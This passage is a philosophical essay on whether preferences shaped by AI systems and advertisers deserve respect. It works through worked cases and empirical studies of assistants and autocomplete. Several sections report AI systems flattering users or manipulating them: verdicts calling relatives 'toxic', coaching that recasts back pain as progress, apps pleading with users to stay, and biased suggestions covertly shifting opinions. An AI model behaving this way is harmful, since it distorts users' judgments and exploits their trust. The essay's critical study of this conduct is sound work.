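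The calculation also shows how a hidden advertisement misleads Graham, who treats it as honest advice and raises his estimate to 0.73 when he should have left it at 0.4. The loss of trust that Tang and colleagues observed after disclosure may therefore be a sensible correction, but it becomes a problem if people also stop trusting answers that nobody paid for. If an honest company's users can't tell whether someone has paid for its advice, a recommendation that should raise their estimate to 0.73 raises it only to 0.54. The company therefore has its own reason to let outsiders check.

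But a commission doesn't have to make advice worse. Suppose the manufacturer paid it only on machines that customers were still using a year later. The adviser would earn more by recommending them to people whom rowing suits, and might give better advice than an honest friend who knew nothing about exercise. An optician profits from selling glasses, but she also tests her customers' eyes. Graham should therefore care less about whether the adviser profits than whether it profits just as much from bad advice.

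### Being a source of income

Another complaint is that a company that shapes someone's wants for money treats him merely as a means. The idea comes from Kant, and Aylsworth discusses a version of it by the philosopher Villarán. A baker who sells Graham a loaf uses him to earn a living, but doesn't treat him merely as a means, because Graham knows this, wants the bread and can refuse it. The chatbot's owner does something worse if it conceals the commission because Graham would object to it, since it then relies on his ignorance and gives him no chance to agree to the arrangement.

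Aylsworth's example shows how a company could make money from changing people's desires without doing this. Ricardo tells a news site that he wants to read a wider range of views, but he keeps returning to the same few partisan outlets. The site then shows him ads hinting that well-read people are attractive, which play on his unconscious wish for sex appeal, and he starts to read more widely. The site profits, and Ricardo gets what he asked for. Aylsworth admits that Ricardo might still resent the method, and that his new desire would then not be autonomous. The site could have avoided this doubt by asking him first.

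If a company has used Graham, he has a complaint against it, and perhaps a right to his money back. It doesn't follow that other people may take his wish to row less seriously. It would be perverse if someone lost his claim to respect because a company had wronged him. The complaint about means is therefore a good reason to regulate advertisers, but it gives little support for discounting the preferences of the people they influence.

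### Keeping whatever sells

A company may keep the sentences that sell and drop the rest, even if every sentence in its advertisement is true and nobody means to mislead. Suppose a company tests two messages about rowing machines in its chatbot. One explains who should avoid rowing, and the other describes how calm people feel after ten minutes of it. The second leads to more sales, so the company keeps it and tests it against a third. After a hundred rounds, a customer named Graham reads the message that has sold best to people like him. He could check each claim and find nothing wrong, but still not learn whether he should avoid rowing, because the tests removed that information.

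Payola and Spotify's Discovery Mode also let money affect which songs people hear, but listeners can judge a song for themselves more easily than Graham can judge a rowing machine before spending £600 on it.

The economist Philip Nelson, whose argument both Arrington and Crisp discuss, thought that customers would be protected because bad products don't sell twice. It doesn't pay to keep advertising a product that people try once and never buy again, so heavy advertising is a sign of quality. A customer can then buy for a silly reason, such as a celebrity's endorsement, and still get a good product. Arrington extends this argument to the feelings that products give people. If a shirt doesn't make people feel well dressed, they won't buy another, and in time shops will stop selling it.

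Crisp replied that people who buy because of persuasive advertising are not judging the product on its merits, so they won't be disappointed if it is worse than its rivals, and will go on buying it as long as the advertising continues. That goes too far, since no campaign could keep people buying a steak sauce that tasted of soap. But Nelson's argument does depend on people buying the product often and discovering its faults quickly. Graham will probably buy one rowing machine in his life. If he stops using it, the seller loses no repeat purchase, and the chatbot's owner may never find out.

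How the company measures success therefore matters a great deal. If it kept the messages that led to machines still in use a year later, the warning about who should avoid rowing might survive, because it would discourage people unsuited to rowing from buying one. The warning has no such benefit for a company that counts clicks or sales.

### If a charity had sent the message

Suppose a heart charity had run the chatbot without earning a commission, and Graham had read the same words. If the profit reduced the authority of his preference, the preference should have more authority in the charity's case.

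A preference may be no stronger as evidence when a charity produced it than when an advertiser did. The charity's staff might believe so firmly in rowing that they recommend it to 60% of the people it suits and 60% of those it doesn't. However sincere they are, the probability that rowing suits someone is still 0.4 after they recommend it. A charity might also test several fundraising films and show the one that brings in the most money, in which case the donors' enthusiasm is weak evidence that this charity makes the best use of their donations.

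The charity wanted Graham to be healthier, and he wanted that too, so he is more likely to stand by his preference after learning where it came from than he would be if a commercial advertiser had produced it. Some people, though, dislike being steered for their own good more than being steered for money, because a salesman doesn't claim to know how they should live.

In *A World without Advertising?* (Practical Ethics, 2012), Crisp proposed a year-long ban on persuasive advertising. A reader raised a similar question about televised charity appeals, which use emotive pictures and music. Crisp replied that it isn't obvious that anyone has a reason to buy after-shave, and that viewers of an appeal may be more aware that it will play on their emotions. He thought that even if an appeal did subvert people's autonomy, it would be better for them to give than not, and better still to give autonomously.

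Viewers who expect an emotional appeal can allow for it, so their awareness matters to the preference's authority. The other points are about the value of the donation. Food helps a hungry child whatever moved the donor to pay for it, so the donation can be good even if the wish to give had a doubtful origin. Commercial products can be good in the same way. If a pharmacy's manipulative advertisement persuades a man to have his blood pressure checked and the check saves his life, he has no reason to regret going.

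Influence from a charity can therefore leave a preference with more authority than the same influence from a business, but mainly because the person who holds it is more likely to accept how it arose. Profit is still a useful warning sign, because Graham can't see how often an adviser recommends things that don't suit people, but he can sometimes find out who pays the adviser.

### A year on the rowing machine

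By the time Graham learns about the commission, he has better evidence than the recommendation. Suppose that 90% of the people whom rowing suits say after a year that they are glad they took it up, and that 15% of the others say so too, out of politeness or because they don't want to admit they wasted £600. If Graham says he is glad, the probability that rowing suits him rises from 0.4 to

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.8

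That is higher than the honest adviser's recommendation could have raised it. The paid recommendation was worthless as evidence, but it led Graham to try something, and the trial produced evidence. Arrington's returning customer has a good argument if he has tried the product and could have noticed if he didn't like it.

The argument weakens if the same company also shaped the satisfaction. Suppose the chatbot becomes Graham's rowing coach. It congratulates him every morning, tells him that his sore back is a sign of progress, and reminds him how unfit he used to be. With this coaching, suppose 60% of the people whom rowing doesn't suit also say they are glad they took it up. Graham's gladness then raises the probability that rowing suits him only to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36), or 0.5. If the coaching made people whom rowing doesn't suit as likely to be glad as those it does, his gladness would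 leave the probability at 0.4.

Even without a coach, Graham might have overrated the machine simply because he had chosen it. The coach makes the distortion worse, and the coach's owner has a reason to want that if satisfied rowers buy more equipment.

Shaping a preference can make satisfying it more enjoyable. Crisp considers a man who gets a small thrill whenever he splashes on his after-shave, because an advertisement has linked it with surfing. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go better, could say that the source of the thrill doesn't matter. Crisp answers that autonomy has a value of its own, and that people may also take pleasure in knowing that they make their own decisions. Still, the thrill is real, so the after-shave benefits the man in one way, at least until the effect of the advertisement wears off. The coach likewise benefits Graham if it makes his mornings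 more fun, but when it tells him that back pain is progress, it makes it harder for him to notice that rowing is hurting him.

He therefore needs some evidence the coach can't easily influence. He could have a physiotherapist examine his back. He could also turn the coach off for a month and see whether he still gets up to row, and whether he enjoys it when nobody congratulates him.

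## Goals and value judgments formed with an AI assistant

People who ask an AI assistant what to aim for, or who is in the wrong, often can't test the answer by trying it, the way someone can find out whether rowing suits them by rowing.

In a hypothetical case, Paula lent her brother Keith £900 to repair his van. He stopped mentioning the loan, then posted photographs of a weekend in Lisbon. Paula asks an AI assistant whether he is taking advantage of her, and it replies that his behaviour is manipulative and that she deserves better. When she asks what to say to him, it writes a message, which she sends unchanged. A week later, it proposes that she spend the year putting herself first and draws up a plan with fewer family weekends. It also completes her sentences when she writes a money-forum post about lending to relatives.

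The assistant has judged another person, written a personal message for her, proposed a goal and completed her writing. There is much less evidence about the goals than about the other three.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could lead people to form false beliefs, make inauthentic value judgments, or act against their values. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a value judgment as inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values, meaning the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations. In its example, someone correctly believes that a local forest matters ecologically, but a conversation with an assistant unconsciously pressures them into the view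 that economic needs should come first.

A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her own health, and so could override her wishes, even if that never happens.

One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, then summarised groups of similar conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages. For value judgments, "none" meant that the assistant helped the user clarify her own values, and "severe" meant that she systematically let it make her moral judgments. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is loose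 for a four-level scale, since a model that rated every mild case as moderate would meet it.

The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments was rarer, but still appeared in more than 0.01%. If people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues suppose for illustration, between 10,000 and 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted value judgments. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

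The researchers then looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. The potential for distortion most often came from the assistant's verdicts on a person's character, usually someone in the user's life. The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Nearly all the users had asked for such verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?", and few pushed back. In another group of conversations, the assistant wrote romantic messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours first.

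Paula would fit this pattern. Its obvious defect is that the assistant has heard only her side, so it doesn't know that Keith's girlfriend paid for the Lisbon trip. Paula can stop lending Keith money without anyone's agreement, but her belief that he is manipulative gives their mother no reason to treat him coldly.

### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, so training on such ratings could reinforce this potential. Users may have liked being told they were right, or they may have needed a clear answer. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked what they thought.

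In about 50 conversations from the main sample, users had sent lovers, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant wrote or coached, and many of these users regretted it. The summary of these conversations illustrates their regret with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are not exact quotations. Such regret is some evidence that the message did not express what the person valued. However, many of the messages had ended in rejection or a quarrel, and people disown things that go badly. Users whose messages succeeded, for example by winning back a partner, had little reason to return and complain that the message didn't sound like them.

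Among the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no confirmed case in which a user's value judgment had become distorted, although a classifier applied that label to some conversations in the rated sample. Their method could easily have missed such cases, because it could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. A user may later reread a message they sent and regret it, but a changed judgment tends to look correct to the person who holds it. Someone who now sincerely believes that a friend is manipulative won't come back to report a distortion. The result is therefore very weak evidence that assistants leave people's values alone, and it can't show that they change them either.

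### Finishing the writer's sentences

Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning people to different assistants and comparing their opinions afterwards. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a 2023 experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

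The later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026), covers weightier questions. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of felonies should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the control group's attitudes did not shift, that participants denied being influenced, and that neither a warning nor a debriefing helped.

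That last finding is a problem for the disclosure test. These people learned about the assistant's bias and kept their opinions, so their opinions pass the simple version of the test. But someone who is told that an assistant is biased, and is sure the bias affected only other people, hasn't really considered whether to keep an opinion that it shaped. Like Martin, she also can't tell whether her own opinion changed.

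In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an opinionated AI assistant's suggestions influence writers. They showed 19 people a replay of their own writing session with the assistant, asked what they had been thinking at each point, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. On the usual account of writing, people think of an idea, put it into words, write it down and then assess it. With the assistant, a suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers therefore started by assessing whether they agreed with the suggestion, and if they did, they built on it. They felt fully in control because they could always have edited the text.

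People who saw suggestions about a topic were much more likely to cover it in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. Some of this overlap may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. But the interviews support the researchers' view that the suggestions influenced what people wrote. Common experience supports it too, since agreeing with a decent sentence is easier than noticing the one you would otherwise have written. If the assistant offers Paula "Family members often exploit generosity", she may find it true enough and never think of how Keith drove her to hospital every week for a month.

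### Taking an assistant's word on right and wrong

Paula asked the assistant outright for her verdict on Keith, and the worth of that verdict depends partly on what she did with the answer. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish two ways of being persuaded. A person who defers believes something because the adviser said it. A person who attends to reasons sees for herself that the point is good, even if she doesn't trust the adviser. Most people are comfortable deferring to physicists about physics, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with believing that eating meat is immoral only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. They object that such deference stunts a person's moral growth, or that the resulting belief isn't authentically hers.

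Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. The advice moved their answers about as much when it supposedly came from ChatGPT as when it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

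In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an assistant their own questions. The researchers had set it up to give half of them absurd answers, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose colleagues weren't doing their share of the work. People who got these answers thought poorly of the assistant, but its later advice about a dilemma influenced them as much as it influenced the others.

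The third experiment, with 663 people, tested whether these results arose because people ignored the adviser and weighed the reasons. Everyone was advised to take the selfish option. One group got sensible reasons, another got a bare recommendation padded out with a restatement of the dilemma, and a third got nonsense, including the opinion of fortune-telling squirrels. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and sensible reasons moved them no further than that. The nonsense moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong.

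Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, found much the same with 1,269 people. Giving reasons did not make advice more acceptable, whether it was credited to a chatbot or a human adviser. They suggest that people may like advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had ChatGPT argue against 130 people's answers to two versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save five. Roughly a third reversed their answer in each version. People who were less confident at the start were more likely to change their answer, while general trust in AI made no difference. Everyone received a counterargument, so some may have changed their answer only because they were asked twice.

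The case for deference is good but incomplete. The sensible reasons in the laptop dilemma amounted to saying that $300 is more than $200, which people already knew, so those reasons couldn't be expected to move them much. Stronger or less familiar reasons might have done better than a bare recommendation. The seven-point shift was also modest, and nobody checked whether it lasted.

### Forming values within a domain

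*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) offers an account of what goes wrong when values do change. It concerns autonomy within a domain, such as medicine, hiring or driving, which a person can lose there and keep elsewhere. One part of this autonomy is skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments in the domain. The other is authentic value formation, the ability to form values and preferences there that are really one's own. A recruiter who sifts 250 applications with software may get worse at reading applications, and she may also slowly come to care more about polished CVs than about fairness.

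They consider a change in a person's values authentic if it fits her practical identity, the central commitments through which she sees the world and decides what to do. She can judge the fit only if she knows about the change, so they propose as a minimum that she must in principle be able to become aware of it. They admit that philosophers agree on little beyond this. They worry more about changed values than lost skills, because practice can restore a skill, but someone whose values have shifted may resist changing them back.

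They cite an experiment in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making its mistakes after the researchers took the AI away. This shows that an AI's influence can outlast its use, but a habit of misreading images is not a value. As evidence that people are unaware of such influence, they cite Jakesch's experiment, in which only 10% of people noticed the assistant's bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it didn't.

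The words "in principle" make the condition very weak. Jakesch's participants could have become aware of the change, since a researcher could have told them. If the condition instead requires that people are likely to notice, it excludes much of ordinary moral development. A nurse who has come to value bluntness after ten years on a ward probably never noticed the change, and the value may suit her well. It seems more reasonable to ask how she responds once she notices.

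To help people notice, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", small obstacles that make someone stop and reflect. A notice about bias would probably do little, since warnings didn't help in the writing experiments. Bhat and colleagues found that the suggestions arrived before writers had finished thinking, so the friction might work better if the assistant asked Paula what she wanted to happen between her and Keith before it drafted anything. Nobody seems to have tested this on a quarrel like hers.

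### Asking a priest, a mentor or a therapist

People have always asked others for advice about their goals and values, and an AI assistant's advice may be no worse. Knowledge at Wharton describes a blind comparison between advice from ChatGPT and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column for The New York Times. Ethics professors and clergy could not tell which advice was more useful, and a random group preferred ChatGPT's 59.6% of the time. The case for consulting a priest instead of an assistant therefore can't rest on the priest giving better advice.

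A better argument is that an assistant's values are harder for Paula to identify than a human adviser's. If she asks a Catholic priest about Keith, she knows roughly which values he will apply, and she may have chosen him because she shares them. He will probably say something about forgiveness, and she can allow for that. If an assistant says she should put herself first, she may take its view for plain good sense.

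People can look at a mentor's own life when judging the mentor's advice. If an older colleague urges Paula to cut back on family weekends, Paula can see whether that colleague seems happy and still hears from her own brothers.

Therapy is the most instructive comparison because it also involves dependence and long confidential talks about other people. Buijsman and colleagues note that mental-health professionals have a duty to help patients recover their autonomy. Sharma and colleagues take their ideal from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore people's ability to sense and act on their own values. A Rogerian therapist would hesitate to call Keith manipulative. She would ask Paula what she had hoped for when she lent the money, and would expect her to need fewer sessions over time. A designer could make an assistant do the same, although the ratings suggest that some users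 would like it less.

Human advisers often fall short of these descriptions. Some priests bully people, and some therapists keep patients for years. People also don't have to choose between human advisers and AI. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans and found that the more religious ones were more open to moral advice from AI, mainly because they tended to seek moral guidance from many sources. This is only a correlation, but it is sensible to use an assistant as one source among several, because someone who also asks her priest and her sister will hear them disagree and have to think the question through.

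### When deferring is one's own choice

Deference doesn't always diminish the person who defers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that children rightly defer to parents and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. Suppose Paula knows that she writes cruel messages when she is angry. While calm, she decides that, for anything to do with Keith, she will send only what the assistant approves. She has a reason for the rule, it covers one kind of decision, and she can drop it whenever she likes. When she follows it while angry, she is acting on her own judgment, made at a better time. There is a good case that the resulting message is hers, even though she didn't write it.

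In the laptop experiment, by contrast, most people said that the assistant had not affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change it. If Landes and colleagues are right that they deferred anyway, they did so without deciding to and against their own view of what counts as a reason, which clearly fails the test of reflective endorsement.

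Harder cases lie in between. Some users in the Claude study asked the assistant whether to shower or eat first, and one summary includes the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone". For someone whose illness makes it hard to start anything, letting the assistant order her morning may be no more troubling than following a list on the fridge, and it may leave her more energy for decisions she cares about. Asking it whether to leave her husband is different. Her choice to defer about breakfast doesn't cover her marriage, and she may have begun deferring about that out of habit.

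This difficulty is greater for goals, because people can drift into them step by step. The Claude study describes users who took detailed plans for businesses, relationships and medical treatment from the assistant and returned after each step for the next instruction. Each step may be reasonable given the one before, and a user could decline the next one at any time, but she may never have chosen the goal. If Paula has skipped four family weekends because they weren't in the plan, she has reason to ask whether she ever wanted to see less of her family or only found the plan easy to follow.

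### Did Paula have a value to distort?

Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant risks disempowering people if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs. This assumes that those values already exist. Before Lisbon, Paula may have had no view about what brothers owe each other. She valued both loyalty and fairness, but nothing in her settled which should take priority when they conflicted. The person in the forest example could be in the same position. If they care about both the wildlife and the jobs, and have never had to rank them, then they have no authentic ranking for an assistant to distort.

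The assumption also makes the ideal less neutral than it sounds. The study's scale gives its best rating to an assistant that offers several perspectives and imposes no judgment. But suppose Keith uses the assistant too, and his settled principle is that sisters should pay for things. The scale would rate the assistant as empowering if it helped him act on that principle, and as a risk if it told him bluntly to repay the £900, as a good friend would.

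One reply is that people have some settled commitments, even if they haven't worked out what follows from them. Regret over a message makes sense only if the message went against a commitment the sender already had. That seems right for the clearest cases, such as a gentle man who sends his former wife a scripted threat. It doesn't help with Paula, because her commitments conflicted.

In her case it may be better to ask whether she is settling the conflict herself or letting the assistant settle it for her. An assistant can contribute a great deal without settling it, for example by reminding her of the month of hospital visits or asking how she would feel if Keith never spoke to her again. If she still decides that he has treated her badly, that judgment could be her own even though she didn't hold it before and would not have reached it alone.

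A person who has really adopted a principle also applies it without the assistant prompting her and when it works against her interests. Next winter Paula's boiler fails, and she borrows £600 from her mother. If she is slow to repay it and thinks families shouldn't count every pound, she probably never held the view she used against Keith.

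## Is AI influence different in kind from ordinary social influence?

Paula could have heard a harsh verdict on Keith from a friend, and people were picking up tastes, opinions and goals from one another long before recommender systems existed. The table compares the seven cases. "Freedom" means freedom to revise or leave, and "benefit" means whether satisfying the preference does the person good. Where someone's story doesn't show whether a test is met, the entry is based on evidence about people in a similar position.

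| Case | What changed | Route | Who gained | Passes | Fails, at least in part | Unmeasured or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martin and X's feed | Political opinions | Posts ranked by predicted reactions, then new accounts to follow | X and the activists | Freedom | Manner | Endorsement, disclosure, benefit |
| Carol and her playlists | A taste in music | Repeated listening | The streaming service, perhaps a record company | All five | None | None |
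| Derek and the campaign's chatbot | An opinion on a local vote | Arguments fitted to him | The campaign | Freedom | Manner, if the chatbot used his fear | Endorsement, disclosure, benefit |
| Sandra and Mateo | A desire for its company | Warmth, constant availability and, in some apps, pleas to stay | The app's owner | None | Manner, freedom, benefit | Endorsement, disclosure |
| GPT-4o's defenders | A wish to keep the model | Months of talk with an agreeable model | OpenAI, through subscriptions | Endorsement | Manner | Disclosure, freedom, benefit |
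| Graham and the rowing machine | A wish to row | A paid recommendation, then months of practice | The manufacturer and the chatbot's owner | Endorsement, freedom, benefit | Manner | Disclosure |
| Paula and her assistant | A judgment of her brother, and a goal | Verdicts, drafts and plans | The assistant's owner, if she comes back | Freedom | Manner | Endorsement, disclosure, benefit |

Carol's taste does best and Sandra's desire does worst, though software helped to produce both. Hardly any entry would change if a person had done the same work in each row, with a radio presenter playing Carol the Malian band, a canvasser frightening Derek about his daughter, and Colin sulking whenever Sandra got up to leave. This is good evidence for the parity view, because we can use the tests to identify what is wrong with an influence without asking whether a machine was involved.

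### The case for treating them alike

Defenders of parity can add that no one was free of influence before AI. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of a self beyond all outside influence "a philosophical fantasy". Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* points out that everyone already lives inside systems such as courts, schools and markets, which make some choices easier than others.

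The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options or changing their cost much. He argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice has a setting that may affect it, and he counts even a romantic moon as part of that setting. In his view, customs nudge people just as planners do.

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, replies that many old cities grew without a planner, and that it doesn't help to call their layout urban planning. Koralus also thinks arrangements that grew out of many people's trial and error have an advantage over designed ones, because they keep correcting themselves. For example, no central office decides what scientists believe, so one team can find another's mistake.

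This is a fair answer to Sunstein, although some customs have gone uncorrected for a very long time. Even if influence is inevitable, some kinds can still be worse than others. Cavalli also starts from the idea that autonomy depends on a person's surroundings, and concludes that we should pay more attention to those surroundings now that software increasingly designs them.

Defenders of the distinctiveness view therefore need to name a feature of AI influence that gives special reason for distrust. The usual candidates are scale, optimization pressure and opacity.

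### Scale

In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) compares Facebook with a speed hump. The hump slows one or two cars at a time, while a single change at Facebook can affect millions of people. In an experiment published in 2014, for instance, researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether the mood of the posts would change what people wrote. Cosmos Institute estimates that recommender systems steer about a fifth of people's waking hours.

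Suppose Ruth's chatbot suggests garden design to forty thousand restless bookkeepers, who all think it over, try it and decide they love it. Each of these preferences might pass all five tests, but the country would have forty thousand more garden designers and fewer of the potters, paramedics and contented bookkeepers that these people might otherwise have become. Koralus describes a similar problem with pensions. A default plan that puts savings into index funds may suit most savers, yet some economists worry that the financial system will become less stable if enough money moves into such funds.

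Scale also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a million people need advice on the same question, and each adviser has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If there are a thousand independent advisers with a thousand clients each, usually between 80,000 and 120,000 people get bad advice, and nearly everyone else could correct them. If all million consult one adviser, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but when a single adviser is wrong, nobody has received different advice that could expose the mistake.

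Those who see AI influence as on a par with ordinary social influence reply that churches, broadcasters and school curricula have also moved millions of people in the same direction. In the Music Lab experiment, showing people download counts was enough to make their song choices converge. A recommender can also make people's tastes diverge, for example by leading Carol to Malian guitar and her neighbour to bluegrass.

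A company can change overnight what its chatbot tells everybody. Churches also reached people on a large scale, but they spoke through thousands of priests, some of whom softened the message or got it wrong. Switching to another chatbot may not provide a second opinion, since Koralus notes that models trained on the same data can give highly correlated answers.

That is a reason to worry about how many people depend on one system, but not a reason for Ruth's husband to take her plan less seriously. It does affect what he can learn from other people's plans. Suppose he starts with even odds on whether garden design is a sensible career, and a chatbot that is right 90% of the time says that it is. The odds rise to 9 to 1. If an independent and equally reliable adviser agrees, they rise to 81 to 1. But if Ruth's friend is only repeating what the same chatbot told her, the odds stay at 9 to 1,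 even if all forty thousand bookkeepers repeat it.

### Optimization pressure

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines a woman called Alice scrolling through a social network. She sees photo after photo of her friends at parties and begins to feel that she stays at home too much. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. The company's software had learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, but nobody at the company planned to make her dissatisfied first.

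Cases like this don't clearly fit the usual definition of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Graff can't convincingly identify who or what has the intention. A company's carefully worded statements are a poor guide to what it intends, if a company can have intentions at all. It's possible that no employee foresaw what would happen to Alice, and the claim that software has intentions is highly controversial.

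Graff discusses an alternative from Pepp and colleagues that does not require intention. They propose that an influence can be manipulation only if its tendency to work helps explain why it occurred. Suppose Alice's friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert while she is feeling left out. His message might affect her exactly as the advertisement did, but he would have sent it whatever mood she was in. The advertisement appeared at that moment because it works on people in her mood.

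However, many respectable influences also meet this condition. Advertisers have always dropped slogans that didn't sell. Congregations keep the hymns that move people and forget the rest, and a religion that interested no one would have died out long ago. The hymn "And Can It Be" has survived nearly three centuries of this selection, but few people would say that this makes a Methodist's love of it any less his own.

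Selection alone doesn't discredit a preference. It matters more what the process selects for and how much time passes before the result is judged. The members of a religion live with its effects for decades, and their children then decide whether to carry on. A tradition that makes people miserable is therefore at some disadvantage, though it can still last, as foot-binding did in China for centuries. A feed runs a new trial every time somebody scrolls. It records Alice's click long before she finds out whether she enjoys the concert, and it may never record that she regretted going.

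Graff also worries about the cumulative effect of such evenings. Suppose Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French. One concert makes little difference, but if the feed determines how she spends most of her evenings, her life stops following her own plans, even though she had some reason to go out each time. Friends can have the same effect, but Brandon would probably hear about her plan to learn French eventually, and he might offer to go out on a different night.

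Optimization therefore makes a preference weaker evidence of what is good for a person to the extent that the process rewards something else. The same is true of preferences shaped by a preacher who keeps whichever sermons bring in the most donations.

### Opacity

Someone who knows that a salesman is flattering her can allow for it. Susser and colleagues think people can usually notice an influence and take it into account when they decide, which is why they don't feel manipulated all the time. They consider digital technology well suited to hidden influence, partly because people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it. Yeung adds that the workings of these systems are complex and that companies usually guard them as trade secrets. Privacy notices do little to help, since reading every policy a person is asked to accept would take 244 hours a year, according to one estimate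 that Yeung cites.

People are often wrong about the causes of their preferences even when no computer is involved. Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which people picked the face they found most attractive and the researchers then handed them a photo of a different one. Most didn't notice the switch and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The effects of upbringing are at least as hard to trace. A woman who can't bear to waste food may have learned this from a grandmother who lived through rationing, a teacher, or a story she heard when she was six, and her parents couldn't tell her which.

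Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim for a possible way to live with opacity. Durkheim accepted that social forces shape people, but thought that people could regain control by studying those forces and steering them together. Machine learning threatens this hope because it can predict what people will do without anyone being able to explain how. But Durkheim also thought that a person who follows an order she doesn't understand can still be free, provided she understands why she should follow it. Rini applies this to bureaucracies, where citizens can't know the grounds for every rule but can have a say in what the whole system is for.

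By that standard, X does better than one might expect. Perhaps nobody can explain why its model gave a post a 6% chance of drawing a reply from a particular user, but anyone can look up that a predicted reply counts for far more than a predicted like. Users had no say in that weighting, though. GPT-4o did worse in April 2025, when OpenAI discovered only after releasing an update that it had been rewarding flattery. Parents' aims are usually easier to see. By the age of twelve, a strict father's daughter knows what he wants from her, and so does her aunt, who may think he asks too much.

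Opacity therefore makes the disclosure test harder to use, because nobody can disclose an unknown cause. A company can still disclose what it trained the system to achieve, which is often more useful. A preference with hidden causes can also gain authority by lasting through years of competing influences. By forty, most people have had the chance to test what their parents taught them against the views of friends, colleagues and spouses. Paula, by contrast, began planning her year around her view of her brother when that view was only a week old.

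### When the features work together

Each of these features also appears in some older form of influence, but Yeung's argument depends on how they combine. A "hypernudge," in Yeung's term, is a nudge that draws on a network of data and adapts continuously to the person it is steering. A driver who is willing to put up with the jolt can take a speed hump at full speed, and the hump does not change in response. If she ignores Google Maps, it calculates a new route from her current position, using live data about her car and the traffic.

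In older kinds of influence, the lack of one feature often limited the harm the others could do. A national broadcaster reached millions of people, but its critics could all watch the same programme. A door-to-door salesman learned which pitches worked, but he could cover only a street or two a day. Parents influence their children in ways nobody fully understands, but they can't test a hundred ways of parenting and keep the most effective one.

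Suppose an assistant learns from its users' ratings that people like to hear that their relatives are toxic. (In the Claude study, users gave more approval than average to conversations with the potential to distort their judgment.) A newspaper advice columnist with the same habit would get angry letters, and a rival columnist might make fun of her. Nobody chose the assistant's habit, and no user could detect it from a single conversation. The assistant also has so many users that when Paula asks a friend for a second opinion, the friend may have been asking it about her own brother and be less likely to point out the problem.

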